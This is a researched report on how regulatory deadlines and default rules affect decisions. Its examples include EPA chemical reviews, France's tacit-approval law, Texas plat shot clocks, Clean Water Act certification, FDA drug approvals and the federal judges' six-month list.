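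Few companies have received an outright refusal. Between June 2016 and 1 July 2025, the EPA completed 2,299 notices, including notices for microbes and new uses of chemicals. It allowed 34 per cent without restrictions and 44 per cent with them, and companies withdrew 21 per cent. It blocked 23, about 1 per cent, and a federal appeals court later threw out nine of those orders. The main effects of the change were long waits and more conditions on production.

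Long waits for EPA review continue. Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm, reports that the agency received 154 premanufacture notices in fiscal year 2025 and completed 135. The 18 notices both received and decided that year took less than six months on average, compared with several years overall. The firm finds this promising, but any notice received and decided in the same fiscal year took at most a year, so the average for this group could be low even if most reviews were getting slower. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), from another law firm, reports a backlog of 571 submissions on 1 June 2026, down from 584 in January.

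### Why new-chemical reviews became slower

The number of findings the EPA had to make on new submissions rose by a little over half, from about 132 a year in fiscal years 2013 to 2015 (a fifth of the average 659 notices received) to an average of 207 a year in 2022 to 2024. The agency says that its workload grew about fivefold, because it went from making findings on 20 per cent of submissions to making them on all of them, but this does not account for the fall in the number of submissions.

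The EPA also had a backlog to clear, and each finding may now take more work. Still, it averaged 135 determinations a year from 2022 to 2024, almost exactly what the 20 per cent figure implies for the years before the reform. So the EPA may be making about as many formal decisions as before. Chemicals that would have gone ahead without a decision under the old default now wait in a queue.

Slow reviews may have discouraged some companies from applying, just as faster procedures attract more applications in von Wangenheim's account. Fees are another likely reason for the decline. The EPA adopted a new fee rule in October 2018, and premanufacture notices fell from 371 in fiscal year 2018 to 178 in fiscal year 2019. The switch of default two years earlier would not by itself explain such a sharp drop.

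The same law, 90-day deadline and default apply to notices for genetically engineered microbes, yet the EPA finished 73 to 97 per cent of them on time each year between 2017 and 2021. It received at most a few dozen a year, reviewed them through a different process, and allowed almost all of them without restrictions. These results show that the EPA can usually meet the deadline without automatic approval if the workload is manageable.

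EPA officials mainly blame the delays on a shortage of staff and money. The office responsible for the law had about 300 full-time-equivalent staff in 2018 and 305 in 2022, when it estimated that it needed 374. In June 2022 the new chemicals division had two human health assessors, whose work is essential to these reviews. About 15 per cent of the division's reviewers had moved permanently to existing chemicals work after a reorganisation in 2020. GAO added that the EPA had planned its workforce poorly. The EPA replied that Congress had not given it enough money for its new duties.

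Bergeson & Campbell report that the pace of reviews had not improved in 2025 despite new funding, new hires and scientists transferred from other offices. New reviewers need lengthy training, so the benefit may come later. Management may also be holding the programme back. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) found that the division did not follow most of the practices GAO recommends for running a federal programme.

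Applicants cause some of the delay. The EPA examined 94 reviews in which it had to redo its engineering assessment because of new information, and found that the rework could add months. On 1 July 2025, 145 of the 436 active notices were waiting for the company to send information or sign an order. Late data about a low-risk chemical would not have mattered much in an office that could approve by staying silent.

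The default determines what happens when the EPA makes no finding. How hard it is to get a favourable finding matters too, and that depends on the standard of proof and how strictly officials apply it. The share of premanufacture notices allowed without restrictions rose from 12 per cent in 2017 to 82 per cent in 2019, then fell to 42 per cent in 2021, although the statute did not change. The order in which the EPA finished reviewing chemicals could explain some of the swing, but such a large change suggests that officials' policy on risk also shifted.

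### Almost no missed deadlines

Officially, the EPA has missed hardly any of its deadlines for reviewing new chemicals. Its regulations let a company voluntarily suspend the 90-day review period, and officials told GAO that they had obtained a suspension in almost every late case. The EPA searched six years of records for reviews that had run late without a suspension and found 22, which it attributed to data entry errors. The agency can also extend the period on its own authority by up to 90 days for good cause, but it had done so only once, after the government shutdown of early 2019.

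The planner's model predicts this kind of record. A company that refuses to suspend the review is still not allowed to produce its chemical after 90 days. It also risks a finding that the EPA has insufficient information, which can lead to an order for more tests before production. Agreeing to wait is therefore usually the better choice. As a result, a statistic based on missed deadlines would show excellent compliance in the years when GAO found that fewer than one review in ten usually finished within 90 days.

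GAO interviewed 19 manufacturers in its 2025 study, and 16 said they had experienced delays. Eleven reported harm to customer relations, and six said delays gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones. GAO selected the notices at random, but the group was too small to represent all applicants, and the auditors did not check every claim.

Favoring existing chemicals can also reduce safety. Industry groups told GAO that new chemicals are typically safer than those they replace, and a senior EPA official agreed that they sometimes are. A chemical already in use generally stays on sale until the EPA restricts it, and the agency finished only one of ten risk evaluations of existing chemicals, including asbestos, by its June 2020 deadline. If the EPA doesn't act, a new solvent stays off the market while an old one stays on sale, even if the old one is worse.

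An environmental group told GAO that speed was the wrong measure, because Congress wanted a thorough evaluation before a chemical entered commerce. This is a fair objection to counting only days. Better statistics would include how many chemicals dropped under the old system later proved harmful, and how many conditions imposed under the new one prevented harm. Without those figures, the benefits of the new system are harder to measure than the longer waits.

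Congress has considered a milder consequence for lateness. Under a House draft that Hill Heat (2026) describes, the head of the EPA would have to explain each missed deadline in writing and could not delegate this. The agency would also have to assign suitable staff within 10 days of receiving a notice and offer the company a meeting within 30. The written explanations might embarrass the agency into working faster, but it would seldom have to write one if voluntary suspensions still pause the deadline.

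### France makes silence mean acceptance

In France, two months without an answer used to count as a refusal for most requests, and the applicant could challenge it in court. A law of 12 November 2013 made silence count as acceptance. It applied to the state from November 2014 and to local authorities a year later. Building permits already worked this way, so the reform was less new to developers than to other applicants.

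The law excluded many requests from the start. Silence still generally means refusal if someone asks for money, appeals against an earlier decision or makes a request outside an established procedure. The same applies to disputes between public bodies and their staff. The government can also exempt further procedures by decree, for example to protect public order. By the government's count, when the rule took effect, silence meant approval in about 1,200 of some 3,600 procedures. An applicant therefore has to check a list to learn whether silence means approval or refusal for her request.

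The French system addresses one problem from the American court cases. The authority's acknowledgement of a request should tell the applicant whether silence will count as acceptance or refusal. If it counts as acceptance, she can ask for a certificate confirming the approval, which may satisfy a bank or a buyer, but she has to get it from the same authority that failed to answer her.

The figure of 1,200 procedures measures how widely the rule applies, not whether it made officials faster. The government chose which requests to exempt, and it had good reason to keep the old default where a mistaken approval could be dangerous or expensive. The requests left under the new rule were therefore probably easier to decide even before 2014, and comparing them with the exempt ones would make the reform look better than it was. The staggered start allows a fairer test for procedures that both the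 state and local authorities handle. For a year, silence meant acceptance from one and refusal from the other, so researchers could compare how waiting times and refusals changed at each from the year before.

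## Changes that tightened the clock: did reviewers answer with denials?

A legislature can also leave the default unchanged but make the deadline harder to avoid. If planners can no longer ask applicants for more time or return files with a few vague comments, they should, in theory, issue more rushed denials. In 2019 Texas tightened its deadline for plats, the maps that divide land into lots, and a federal court did much the same for state reviews of water pollution from dams and pipelines. City officials and lawyers have described denials as a way to cope with both deadlines, but there seem to be no published counts showing whether denials increased.

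### What Texas changed in 2019

Before September 2019, a Texas city had to "act on" a plat within 30 days of filing, or the law deemed the plat approved. If both a planning body and the city council had to act, each had 30 days. In *HB 3167* (2020), Ramos, a city attorney in Fort Worth, and Killen, a lawyer for developers, describe a complaint that some local governments met the deadline by simply denying applications, with generic comments that did not fully explain what was wrong.

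If the complaint is accurate, Texas already had rushed denials before it tightened the clock, and the new law was partly a response to them. A large number of denials after 2019 would therefore be weak evidence that the law caused them, unless we also had a figure for the years before.

The law was HB 3167. The House Research Organization's *Preventing delays in city and county approval for developments* (2019) analyses the bill as it stood that April:

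- A city would have to approve or disapprove a plat within 30 days, not merely act on it. Counties, which had 60 days, would also get 30, plus another 30 if the applicant asked for them.
- A disapproval would need written reasons, each citing the law behind it. No reason could be arbitrary or intended to delay approval.
- The applicant could answer the objections whenever she liked. The city would then have 15 days to decide again, and silence would mean approval.
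- In this second round, the city could rely only on reasons it had already given, and would have to approve the plat if the applicant had dealt with all of them.
- If the applicant sued, the city would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that its disapproval was lawful.
- The city could not even ask an applicant to waive a deadline.

The final law, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 3167* (2019), took effect on 1 September 2019 and also covers site plans, construction plans and land development applications. The Senate's analysis, listed as the Texas Legislature's *H.B. 3167*, shows that a city could also approve a plat with conditions, and that the same 15-day rule applied when the applicant responded to those conditions.

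Suppose a developer files a plat on 1 June. The city has until 1 July to decide, and disapproves it because the drains are too small. She sends new drawings on 20 July. The city must answer by 4 August, and it may consider only whether she has fixed the drains.

Having to give specific reasons makes a denial more work, which in theory protects an unread application from being denied. But a planner who has only one chance to object has good reason to list every possible defect on day 30, including some that a phone call would have cleared up. If she cannot ask for more time, a denial is one of the few ways left to get it. Conditional approval is an alternative when she knows enough about the project to write the conditions.

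Opponents of the bill objected that it would prevent a city from raising problems created by an applicant's revision. For example, if a developer moved a road to make room for bigger drains, and the road then met the highway at a blind bend, the city could no longer object to the bend. Supporters answered that 30 days were more than enough to learn the details of a proposal and investigate the facts.

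### How Texas cities responded

Andrew Linseisen, an assistant director in Austin's development department, testified against the bill. After it passed, he said the real problem was having to be on time with every application, not the 30-day limit itself. The city already had a review period of 20 business days, but the department had aimed to be on time with 90 per cent of applications. According to Thornton (2019), in *City prepares for ‘shot clock’ bill with code amendments*, the department had submitted its budget before the bill passed, so it could not ask for more staff that year. The council instead changed the criteria for subdivision applications and allowed a land use commission to take up some of them.

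Linseisen also said that the city might deny modified plans entirely instead of working through any new problems they raised. He was predicting rushed denials, but he opposed the bill and spoke days before it took effect. It is also unclear how Austin could have done this lawfully, because it had to approve a revised plan that dealt with every objection.

Arlington's notice to builders, *Arlington to Implement Changes Driven by New State Laws*, explains that developers used to submit plans at any time, get comments and resubmit, often more than once. Under the new law, the city would accept applications only during a limited window before a scheduled planning and zoning meeting. The city acknowledged that this would be less convenient.

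A filing window lets reviewers control their workload better without denying applications. However, a developer who misses the window has to wait for the next one, and the clock doesn't run during the wait. If the window opened one day a month, developers who finished their plans at random times would wait about two weeks on average, and the city could still report that it decides every application within 30 days.

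Texas amended the rules again with HB 3699, in force since 1 September 2023. *Post Session Update*, a briefing for a Texas city, calls it the first major amendment of the shot clock since 2019. The bill reduced what the clock covers but made it harder for cities to avoid. The Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to municipal regulation of subdivisions* deletes "plan" from the definitions that apply to cities, which leaves plats. A city must now approve a plat that satisfies the state's subdivision law, where the earlier text referred to "all applicable regulations". *H.B. No. 3699* (2023) also says that cities have no power over the completeness of an application unless the law explicitly grants it, which makes it harder for a city to delay the start of the clock by calling an application incomplete. An earlier version of the bill called for cities to publish a full list of the documents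 they require.

The 2023 law also lets a city council delegate approvals to its employees. That may prevent more rushed denials than any rule about giving reasons, because a planner who can approve the plat herself does not lose two of her four weeks waiting for a meeting.

No statewide figures seem to exist for approvals, denials or total time to final approval before and after either law. The Texas evidence therefore consists of a complaint about denials before 2019, one official's forecast and some notices about new procedures. It doesn't show whether the tighter clock caused more denials.

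City records could settle much of this. The clock began to apply to site plans in 2019 and stopped applying to them in cities in 2023. If the clock causes denials, cities should have denied more site plans after the first change and fewer after the second. Counties would be another test because their time limit was cut from 60 days to 30, while cities had 30 days all along. Researchers would also need to know which procedure each applicant used, since the City of Kyle's *HB 3167 Subdivision Process* lists both a standard and an alternative one.

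### A year to certify water quality

Under section 401 of the Clean Water Act, a company that needs a federal licence for a project that may discharge into American waters must first ask the state to certify that the discharge will meet water-quality requirements. The state can certify it, refuse, or certify it with conditions that become part of the federal licence. If the state doesn't act within a "reasonable period" of no more than one year, it waives its right to decide.

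After the state misses its deadline, the federal agency still has to decide whether to approve the project. But the state loses its veto and its chance to set conditions, and the effects may last for decades. For example, the original licence for a group of dams on the Klamath River, in California and Oregon, ran from 1954 to 2006.

States and applicants found a way around the one-year deadline. Shortly before the year ended, the applicant withdrew its request and filed it again, and the state treated this as a new request with a new year. The state never missed a deadline, and the applicant avoided a denial. In effect, they extended the deadline by consent, and they could do so indefinitely.

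The Klamath dams show how far this could go. Their owner, PacifiCorp, applied for certification in 2006. The dams did not meet modern environmental standards, and improving them would presumably have cost more than it was worth. In 2010 the company, both states and several other groups agreed on a plan to remove some of the dams. The agreement required PacifiCorp to withdraw and refile its requests as often as necessary to keep the states from losing their right to decide on them. Each year the company sent a one-page letter withdrawing the request and resubmitting it unchanged. Meanwhile, it ran the dams on annual interim licences.

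The Hoopa Valley Tribe, whose reservation is downstream, was not a party to the agreement. In 2012 it asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses hydropower dams, to declare that the states had waived their authority. FERC refused because it considered each refiling a separate request.

The tribe won on appeal in *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2019). The D.C. Circuit held that withdrawing and refiling the same request under an agreement with the state does not restart the one-year deadline, so California and Oregon had waived their say over the project. The court treated the states' "deliberate and contractual idleness" as a failure to act and noted that the request had been complete and ready for review for more than a decade.

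The opinion also has one of the few statistics on the subject. When the parties filed their briefs, 27 of the 43 licence applications before FERC were waiting for a state's certification, and four of those had been waiting for more than ten years. Long waits were therefore common for hydropower. But the figures cover one agency's files at one point in time, and they do not show how many applicants wanted the delay, as PacifiCorp apparently did.

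The court left open two ways of getting more time. It did not decide what happens if an applicant withdraws its request and submits a substantially different one. It also noted that the Second Circuit, which covers New York, had mentioned that a state that receives an incomplete application could issue a "denial without prejudice", which refuses certification but leaves the applicant free to apply again.

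FERC soon applied the ruling to other projects. In April 2019 it found that California had waived its authority over the Middle Fork American River project, where the applicant had withdrawn and refiled every year since 2012. According to the Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Holds That California Waived Clean Water Act Authority* (2019), California had taken an active part and sometimes directly asked for the refiling. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program records that in August FERC made a similar finding against New York over the Constitution Pipeline, and that in December the Supreme Court declined to review the Hoopa Valley decision.

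But in a Vermont case, FERC found no waiver because the applicant had refiled to give itself more time to consider its own studies. The Troutman Energy Report's *FERC's Clean Water Action Section 401 Waiver Analysis Continues to Evolve* (2021) explains that the question had become whether the state had tried to extend the one-year deadline. That test makes sense if the aim is to stop states from stalling, but it doesn't help a downstream tribe waiting for a decision. *The Pendulum Swings Back* (Christensen, 2026) describes the court opinions on section 401 procedure as complex and contradictory.

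### Did states deny more requests?

There are good reasons to expect that states responded with denials. A state that misses the one-year deadline may lose its influence over a dam for half a century. A denial without prejudice takes little more than a letter, and because the applicant can reapply, the state has less reason to fear blocking a sound project. Such a denial is the obvious replacement for withdrawal and refiling when a state only needs more time.

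Nossaman's *EPA Proposes Limitations To States' Clean Water Act Section 401 Permitting Power* (2026) reports that some states, including California, have denied requests without prejudice or asked applicants to withdraw them. The law firm gives no numbers, so its account is evidence that the practice exists but not that it became more common after 2019. Comparing the years before and after the ruling would also require accounting for changes in the federal rules, since the EPA replaced its 1971 regulations in 2020 and reversed most of the new ones in 2023.

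The EPA (2026) announced another change on 2 December 2026, a final rule that will bar states from asking applicants to withdraw and resubmit their requests. One federal checklist will determine what an applicant must supply to start the review. The agency's head, Lee Zeldin, said that some states had "weaponized this process to block or delay projects" for reasons unrelated to water quality. The rule takes effect 60 days after its official publication, according to Headwaters Wire's *EPA finalizes rule limiting state Clean Water Act 401 reviews* (2026), so the 2023 rule applies for now.

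The new rule gives states less control over starting and restarting the clock. If a state needs a fish migration study that is not on the checklist, it will have to obtain the study during the year or decide without it. The EPA's announcement does not mention denials without prejudice, so states can presumably still use them, and they should become more common. It will take some time to find out, because requests filed under the rule cannot reach the one-year limit before 2028.

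Congress may also have limited denials. On 3 December the president signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* describes as the biggest overhaul of federal permitting in decades. Under the act, a state cannot refuse a project that could meet water-quality requirements with modifications, according to UA.News' *US Environmental Protection Agency limits states’ ability to block pipelines*, which summarises a report in The Hill. More than 120 organisations had urged Congress to reject the bill's Clean Water Act provisions (Center for Biological Diversity, *Over 120 Organizations Oppose Attacks on Clean Water Act in Permitting Bill*, 2026).

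If the signed text contains this limit, a state will find it harder to use a denial to get more time. It may instead certify the project with strict conditions. But a state that has not finished its review may not know whether any modification would be enough, and if it denies certification, the applicant could argue that it had no right to do so.

### What a count of denials mixes together

Even a complete count of denials would not settle whether the clock had made decisions worse. Suppose a city denied 5 of 100 plats in the year before a new deadline and 60 of 100 in the year after. The increase could be a mixture of very different decisions:

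| What the refusal really is | Example | What usually happens next |
|---|---|---|
| A sound application refused | The city misreads its own rule on road widths | The applicant sues, gives up, or later wins approval for the same map |
| An incomplete application returned | The drainage study is missing | The applicant adds the study and gets her approval |
| A request for more time | Nobody has finished reading the file | The applicant refiles the same documents and the review continues |

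Some of the 60 may also be bad projects that the city used to approve without noticing the problem.

A denial is clearly a mistake only when the application was sound. Returning an incomplete application may not harm the applicant if the city used to request the missing study in an informal email that nobody counted as a denial. If the city denies an application because it needs more time, the harm depends on how much time it takes and whether the applicant has to pay a second fee or go to the back of the queue.

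What happens after the refusal helps to tell these cases apart. If the developer adds a study and gets her approval, the application was probably incomplete. If the city approves an identical map two months later, the refusal was either a mistake or a request for time, and researchers would need the city's letter and the reviewer's notes to decide which. A denial without prejudice at least suggests that the city wanted more time. The cases are harder to tell apart in Texas, where a city has to cite a legal requirement and cannot give lack of time as its reason, so a request for time will look like a list of defects.

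Conditional approvals also make it harder to compare denials between cities. One Texas city might approve a plat on condition that the developer enlarges the drains, while another disapproves it because the drains are too small. In both cities the developer has to send new drawings and gets an answer within 15 days, but only the second records a denial.

### Why total time is a better measure

An applicant cares more about when she can build than about how many letters she gets first. Suppose a city disapproves a plat on day 30, the developer answers 20 days later, and the city approves it on day 65. A neighbouring city also disapproves a plat on day 30, but then twice finds the developer's answers inadequate. If each round takes as long as in the first city, she gets her approval on day 135. Both cities initially refused one application, but if plats used to take 90 days in each, the new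 deadline shortened the wait by 25 days in the first city and lengthened it by 45 in the second.

The measurement has to begin before the official clock does. In Arlington it should start when the developer is ready to file, or at least when she first asks the city for comments. The Housing Affordability Institute's *Permit Shot Clock*, an explainer that supports these laws, says applicants in Minnesota depend on months or even years of private negotiation before the 60 days begin. Figures based on the official clock would leave out that time.

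The measurement also has to include applicants who give up. Suppose all 100 developers in a city used to get approval after 90 days. Under the new deadline, 40 get it on day 30, 20 get it on day 120 after a denial, and 40 abandon their plans. The average time to approval has fallen from 90 days to 60, but only because it leaves out the 40 who gave up. A safer measure is the share of all applicants who have final approval six months after first filing, which here has dropped from 100 per cent to 60.

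A city could get a perfect score on this measure by approving every application on the first day, so researchers would also need evidence of quality, such as how many of the new subdivisions flood or need their roads rebuilt. If the 40 abandoned projects would all have flooded, the city benefited from the new deadline.

### What supporters concede, and what they propose

Some supporters of shot clocks accept that a deadline can cause denials. *Time’s up*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours less regulation, calls this "denial by deadline". It warns that if the deadline is too short for a technically complex application, agencies may deny the application preemptively to avoid automatic approval.

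The Institute offers no example or estimate, and it admits that the evidence on permitting shot clocks is limited. Its case that they work relies mainly on research about federal courts and rulemaking, where a missed deadline rarely results in a permit. A judge hurrying to meet a time target does not face the same choice as a planner who can protect herself by denying the application. The concession is therefore useful mainly because it comes from people who want more of these laws. The Institute also leaves understaffed small cities, where the problem is most likely, to "a separate analysis".

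One remedy is to give difficult applications more time. According to the Housing Affordability Institute, Florida allows 30 business days to review the building permit for a house of up to 7,500 square feet and 60 for a larger one. For a site-specific permit based on an already approved master design, the limit is 12. Under the state's separate rules for development applications, the city has 120 days, or 180 if the project needs a public hearing. Size and hearings are crude signs of difficulty, but applicants can check them in advance, and the reviewer cannot extend the deadline by calling an application complicated.

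The Housing Affordability Institute also wants flexible zoning, because projects that need discretionary or conditional approval can spend too long in negotiation before the clock starts. Applications for projects the zoning already permits should also be quicker to read, so reviewers would be less tempted to deny them unread. The institute's proposal to combine fee refunds with automatic approval could make reviewers more tempted to do so, because both penalties apply when a reviewer misses the deadline, and a denial on the last day avoids both.

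Another proposal is to let somebody else do the review. In Arizona's larger cities, a qualified third party can review plans for a single-family house if the city has not responded within 15 working days. Texas adopted a broader law, HB 14, in 2023, which lets a third party review plats, plans and permits if the local authority is 15 days late, according to the National Law Review. Both arrangements avoid the worst result of automatic approval, a permit for plans that nobody has read, and they add reviewers where a city has too few.

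But the Texas remedy is available only if the authority has issued no decision. If an overworked planner disapproves the plat on day 30, the planner has met the deadline, and the developer cannot take the plat to a third-party reviewer. To discourage rushed denials, the legislature would have to allow third-party review after a disapproval too, at least when the authority's reasons are generic or the developer has answered all of them.

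## Statistics on decisions made under a deadline

Nobody seems to have counted plat denials across Texas, but drug regulators and judges also work to deadlines, and researchers have the dates of thousands of their decisions. Missing one of these deadlines does not trigger automatic approval. A drug stays off the market if its review runs late, which has been the rule since 1962, and a motion stays undecided if the judge misses the deadline. Studies of these decisions can therefore show how time pressure affects them, but not what further effect automatic approval would have.

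### Drug approvals before and after 1992

For two decades before 1992, the FDA faced no effective deadline for reviewing new drugs. That year, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act made drug companies pay fees, which the agency used to expand its staff. In return, the agency accepted review targets of six months for priority drugs and 12 months for the rest. Priority drugs are those that fill a gap in treatment or improve significantly on existing drugs. In 1997, Congress cut the 12-month target to 10 months.

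The FDA had to review 90% of drugs on time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. Once a drug was late, it no longer counted towards the goal, so reviewers had less reason to hurry its review.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) covers 1,034 drugs with new active ingredients that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. It estimates, for each month of the review, how likely the agency was to approve a drug still under review. The table gives the results for standard drugs, relative to a common baseline.

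| When the company applied | Deadline | Month 10 | Month 12 | Month 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1993 | None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 1993 to 1997 | 12 months | 0.4 | 11.7 | 1.5 |
| After 1997 | 10 months | 7.8 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

When the deadline moved from month 12 to month 10, the peak in approvals moved with it, which is hard to explain without the deadline. Priority drugs followed a similar pattern, with the FDA about eight times as likely to approve one in the sixth month as in the fourth. But the drop after the deadline was uneven. Approvals of priority drugs were still common in months seven and nine, and under the 10-month deadline the fall after month 10 was not statistically significant. Even so, these are the clearest data on the prediction that decisions bunch before a deadline.

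Carpenter and colleagues excluded drugs that the FDA rejected, partly because the records were incomplete. They also expected the incentives to be different, since a rejection just before the deadline often returns the work to the company and carries much less risk for the agency's reputation than an approval. The study therefore cannot be used to count the reviewers who met their deadline by rejecting a drug.

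### Were the last-minute approvals less safe?

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn had already studied the safety of these drugs in a 2008 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In an account by the Harvard News Office (2008), Carpenter said that drugs approved just before the deadline were two to three times more likely to leave the market over safety concerns. They were also two to seven times more likely to receive a "black box", a prominent safety warning on the label.

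The FDA disputed the analysis at once. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, Janet Woodcock, who directed the agency's drug evaluation, said the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready and called the deadlines "guidelines". Another official had told managers earlier that year that they could miss a deadline if necessary. This permission may have eased the pressure from 2008 on, but it is little evidence of how much pressure reviewers faced in the earlier years the article covered.

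The 2012 study covered a longer period, with 337 drugs submitted from 1993 to 2006. It compared drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline with those approved earlier or later. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the year, priority status, the number of existing drugs for the same disease and the company's experience. The intervals below are calculated from their standard errors.

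| What happened after approval | Odds relative to drugs approved at other times | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.3 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 | 1.5 to 32 |
| Manufacturer stopped selling a dosage form | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

Drugs approved just before the deadline also led to more safety alerts. The result for dosage forms could easily be chance. The interval for withdrawals is very wide, presumably because few drugs are withdrawn, so the true effect could be modest or very large.

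The comparison could also be skewed because the FDA may approve easy drugs months early, leaving the difficult ones to reach the deadline. If difficult drugs are also riskier, they will cause more problems later even if nobody rushed the review. Carpenter and colleagues tried to correct for this by matching drugs that appeared similar, and none of their checks found a significant effect in the opposite direction. They accept that hidden differences between the groups could still explain some of the result.

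They suspect the damage happens at the end of the review, when the agency settles the label's wording. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained that deadlines made them rush labels and left too little time to consult outside experts. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were less likely than earlier drugs to go before an advisory committee. It is less clear whether this was especially true of drugs decided at the last minute, since only one of two statistical models found a significant difference.

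If rushed labels are the main cause, many of these drugs deserved approval but needed a clearer warning or a different dose. The equivalent error in a building permit would be approving a sound project without a needed condition about drainage. A count of wrongly approved projects would miss this kind of error.

FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli rejected the follow-up too. In *Time Enough for Safety*, they argue that it contains several clear data errors and omits obvious differences between the drugs. When they corrected the data and accounted for those differences, the link between deadlines and safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant". The agency has an interest in this answer, but the objection is plausible because there were so few withdrawals that a handful of wrong dates could change the result. The study is therefore good evidence that deadlines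 change when the FDA approves drugs, but researchers still dispute whether they make the approvals less safe, as Gersen and O'Connell's general warning about quality would suggest.

### December and the end of the month

Researchers can get around the problem of difficult drugs by looking at dates unrelated to how long a drug has been under review. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) covers 3,312 American approvals from 1980 to 2016 and 4,871 from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 15 per cent of approvals in the United States and 21 per cent elsewhere, compared with the roughly 8 per cent expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year.

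American approvals were also about 45 per cent more common in the last ten days of a month than in other ten-day periods. Approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year only in Asia. Cohen and colleagues know of no country that formally judges its drug regulators by calendar-year output, and the FDA reports its approvals by fiscal year, which ends in September. The researchers conclude that officials like to finish pending work before a break.

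The quality of decisions seems to have suffered. American drugs approved in December had about 20 per cent more reports of harmful side effects than drugs for the same disease approved in other months of the same year, and the gap was similar in Europe. Drugs approved at the end of a month had over 20 per cent more reports in the United States and about 8 per cent more in Europe. In years when American regulators left an unusually large share of their approvals until December, the December drugs had even more reports of side effects.

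Cohen and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- Regulators might save complicated drugs for the end of the year. But December drugs were no more novel in their chemistry or in how they worked, and allowing for the disease and the size of the market did not remove the gap.
- Companies might send in weak applications timed for a lax December review. But drugs that were due for a decision in December, judging by when the company applied, did not have more reports.
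- People might simply take more of the December drugs. But the gap remained in the American data after allowing for how widely patients used each drug.

The evidence that haste caused the problems is therefore somewhat better than in the deadline studies, but reports of side effects are still a weak measure of safety, because anyone can send one and each records only a suspicion. This weakness affects the paper's most alarming estimate, that rushed review causes between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. The lower figure assumes 77 December approvals a year in the United States and the EU, with about 1,200 reports for a typical drug. A 20 per cent increase gives around 18,500 extra reports, and about 7.6 per cent of those, or 1,400, mention a death. But a patient who was already seriously ill may have died of the illness rather than the drug.

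Cohen and colleagues also admit that if regulators are normally too cautious, hasty approvals could do more good than harm by getting useful drugs to some patients sooner. Their data do not measure this benefit.

Drug regulators in a hurry approve more, whereas the hypothetical planner with an unread file and no duty to give reasons denies it. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the public judges an agency by how many drugs it approves. A company protests against a refusal straight away, while the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear, so regulators worry more about refusing a sound drug than about approving a harmful one. A planner facing a room full of angry neighbours may worry more about approving. Time pressure probably pushes reviewers towards whichever answer brings them less trouble, so we cannot infer from the drug results which way a zoning office would lean. Cohen and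 colleagues also lacked the dates of rejections, so regulators may have hurried those as well.

They propose two remedies. A regulator could limit approvals in any month to twice the monthly average of the previous 11 months. Or it could hold the drugs it approves in late December and review them again in January before they go on sale. The second remedy delays patients' access by a few weeks but gives the regulator a chance to catch mistakes made in a hurry. A permit office could do the same with approvals from the last day of its clock, but only if the law gave it the extra days.

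### Judges who must report old motions

American federal judges have life tenure and fixed salaries, so they face little penalty for missing a deadline. But twice a year the courts publish a list of judges with motions pending for more than six months or civil cases older than three years. The U.S. Courts' *CJRA Appendix A* (2025), the list for 30 September 2025, shows 9,345 overdue motions nationwide.

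Public embarrassment is enough to change when judges decide. *The Six-Month List and the Unintended Consequences of Judicial Accountability*, an article in the *Cornell Law Review*, draws on all federal civil cases from 1980 to 2017 and a sample of motions for summary judgment, which ask a judge to decide a case without a trial. Judges closed many more cases and decided more motions in the week before the list came out. The list shortened the time motions took by 10 to 30 days on average, but the motions least likely to appear on it took longer. Judges who have to clear motions that are nearly six months old put off newer ones, much as a permit office would put off applications that have no deadline.

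The article also found what it calls suggestive evidence that judges made more errors. *Non-Monetary Incentives and Bureaucratic Performance* (Petkun, 2026) tests this more convincingly. A motion filed just after a cut-off date, 1 March or 30 August, can wait about six months longer before appearing on the list than one filed just before it. Whether a lawyer files on 29 August or 2 September is mostly a matter of chance, so the motions on either side of the date should be much alike. Any difference in how judges treat them is probably due to the list.

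This would fail if lawyers chose their filing dates with the list in mind. The study's statistical appendix, *Social Sanctions & Bureaucratic Performance* (2025), which covers motions filed from 2005 to 2014, finds an uneven number of filings around the August date, but the unevenness disappears in the adjusted figures.

Judges resolved the motions most exposed to the list about 14 per cent faster than the least exposed. Some of this time was lost later in the case, and appeals courts were more likely to reverse the decisions. Petkun estimates that, across all motions, the list cuts the time to resolve a motion by about 4 per cent. That is a small gain for a reform that also seems to produce more mistakes, although supporters of permit deadlines often cite research on the courts.

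Reversals probably show only some of the mistakes. The loser can appeal when a judge grants summary judgment, because that ends the case. But when a judge wrongly denies it, the case continues towards trial, the parties usually cannot appeal at that point, and many will settle instead. So if judges in a hurry tend to deny motions, most of their mistakes will not show up in reversal rates.

In a review of the Cornell article on Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend new research, the reviewer recalls that Judge Gertner feared the list led judges to dismiss cases they would otherwise have kept. Another judge told the reviewer much the same. According to the reviewer, the article's most important conclusion is that the list should be abolished. This seems reasonable given a 4 per cent saving, although a litigant who has waited two years for a ruling on a motion might disagree.

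### Pennsylvania's money-back guarantee

Under its PAyback programme, Pennsylvania has promised since November 2023 to refund the application fee if a state agency misses its deadline on a permit. The state's Department of Environmental Protection reports that it had received 108,604 applications and requests under the programme by 4 August 2026. Two were overdue, and the department had never refunded a fee.

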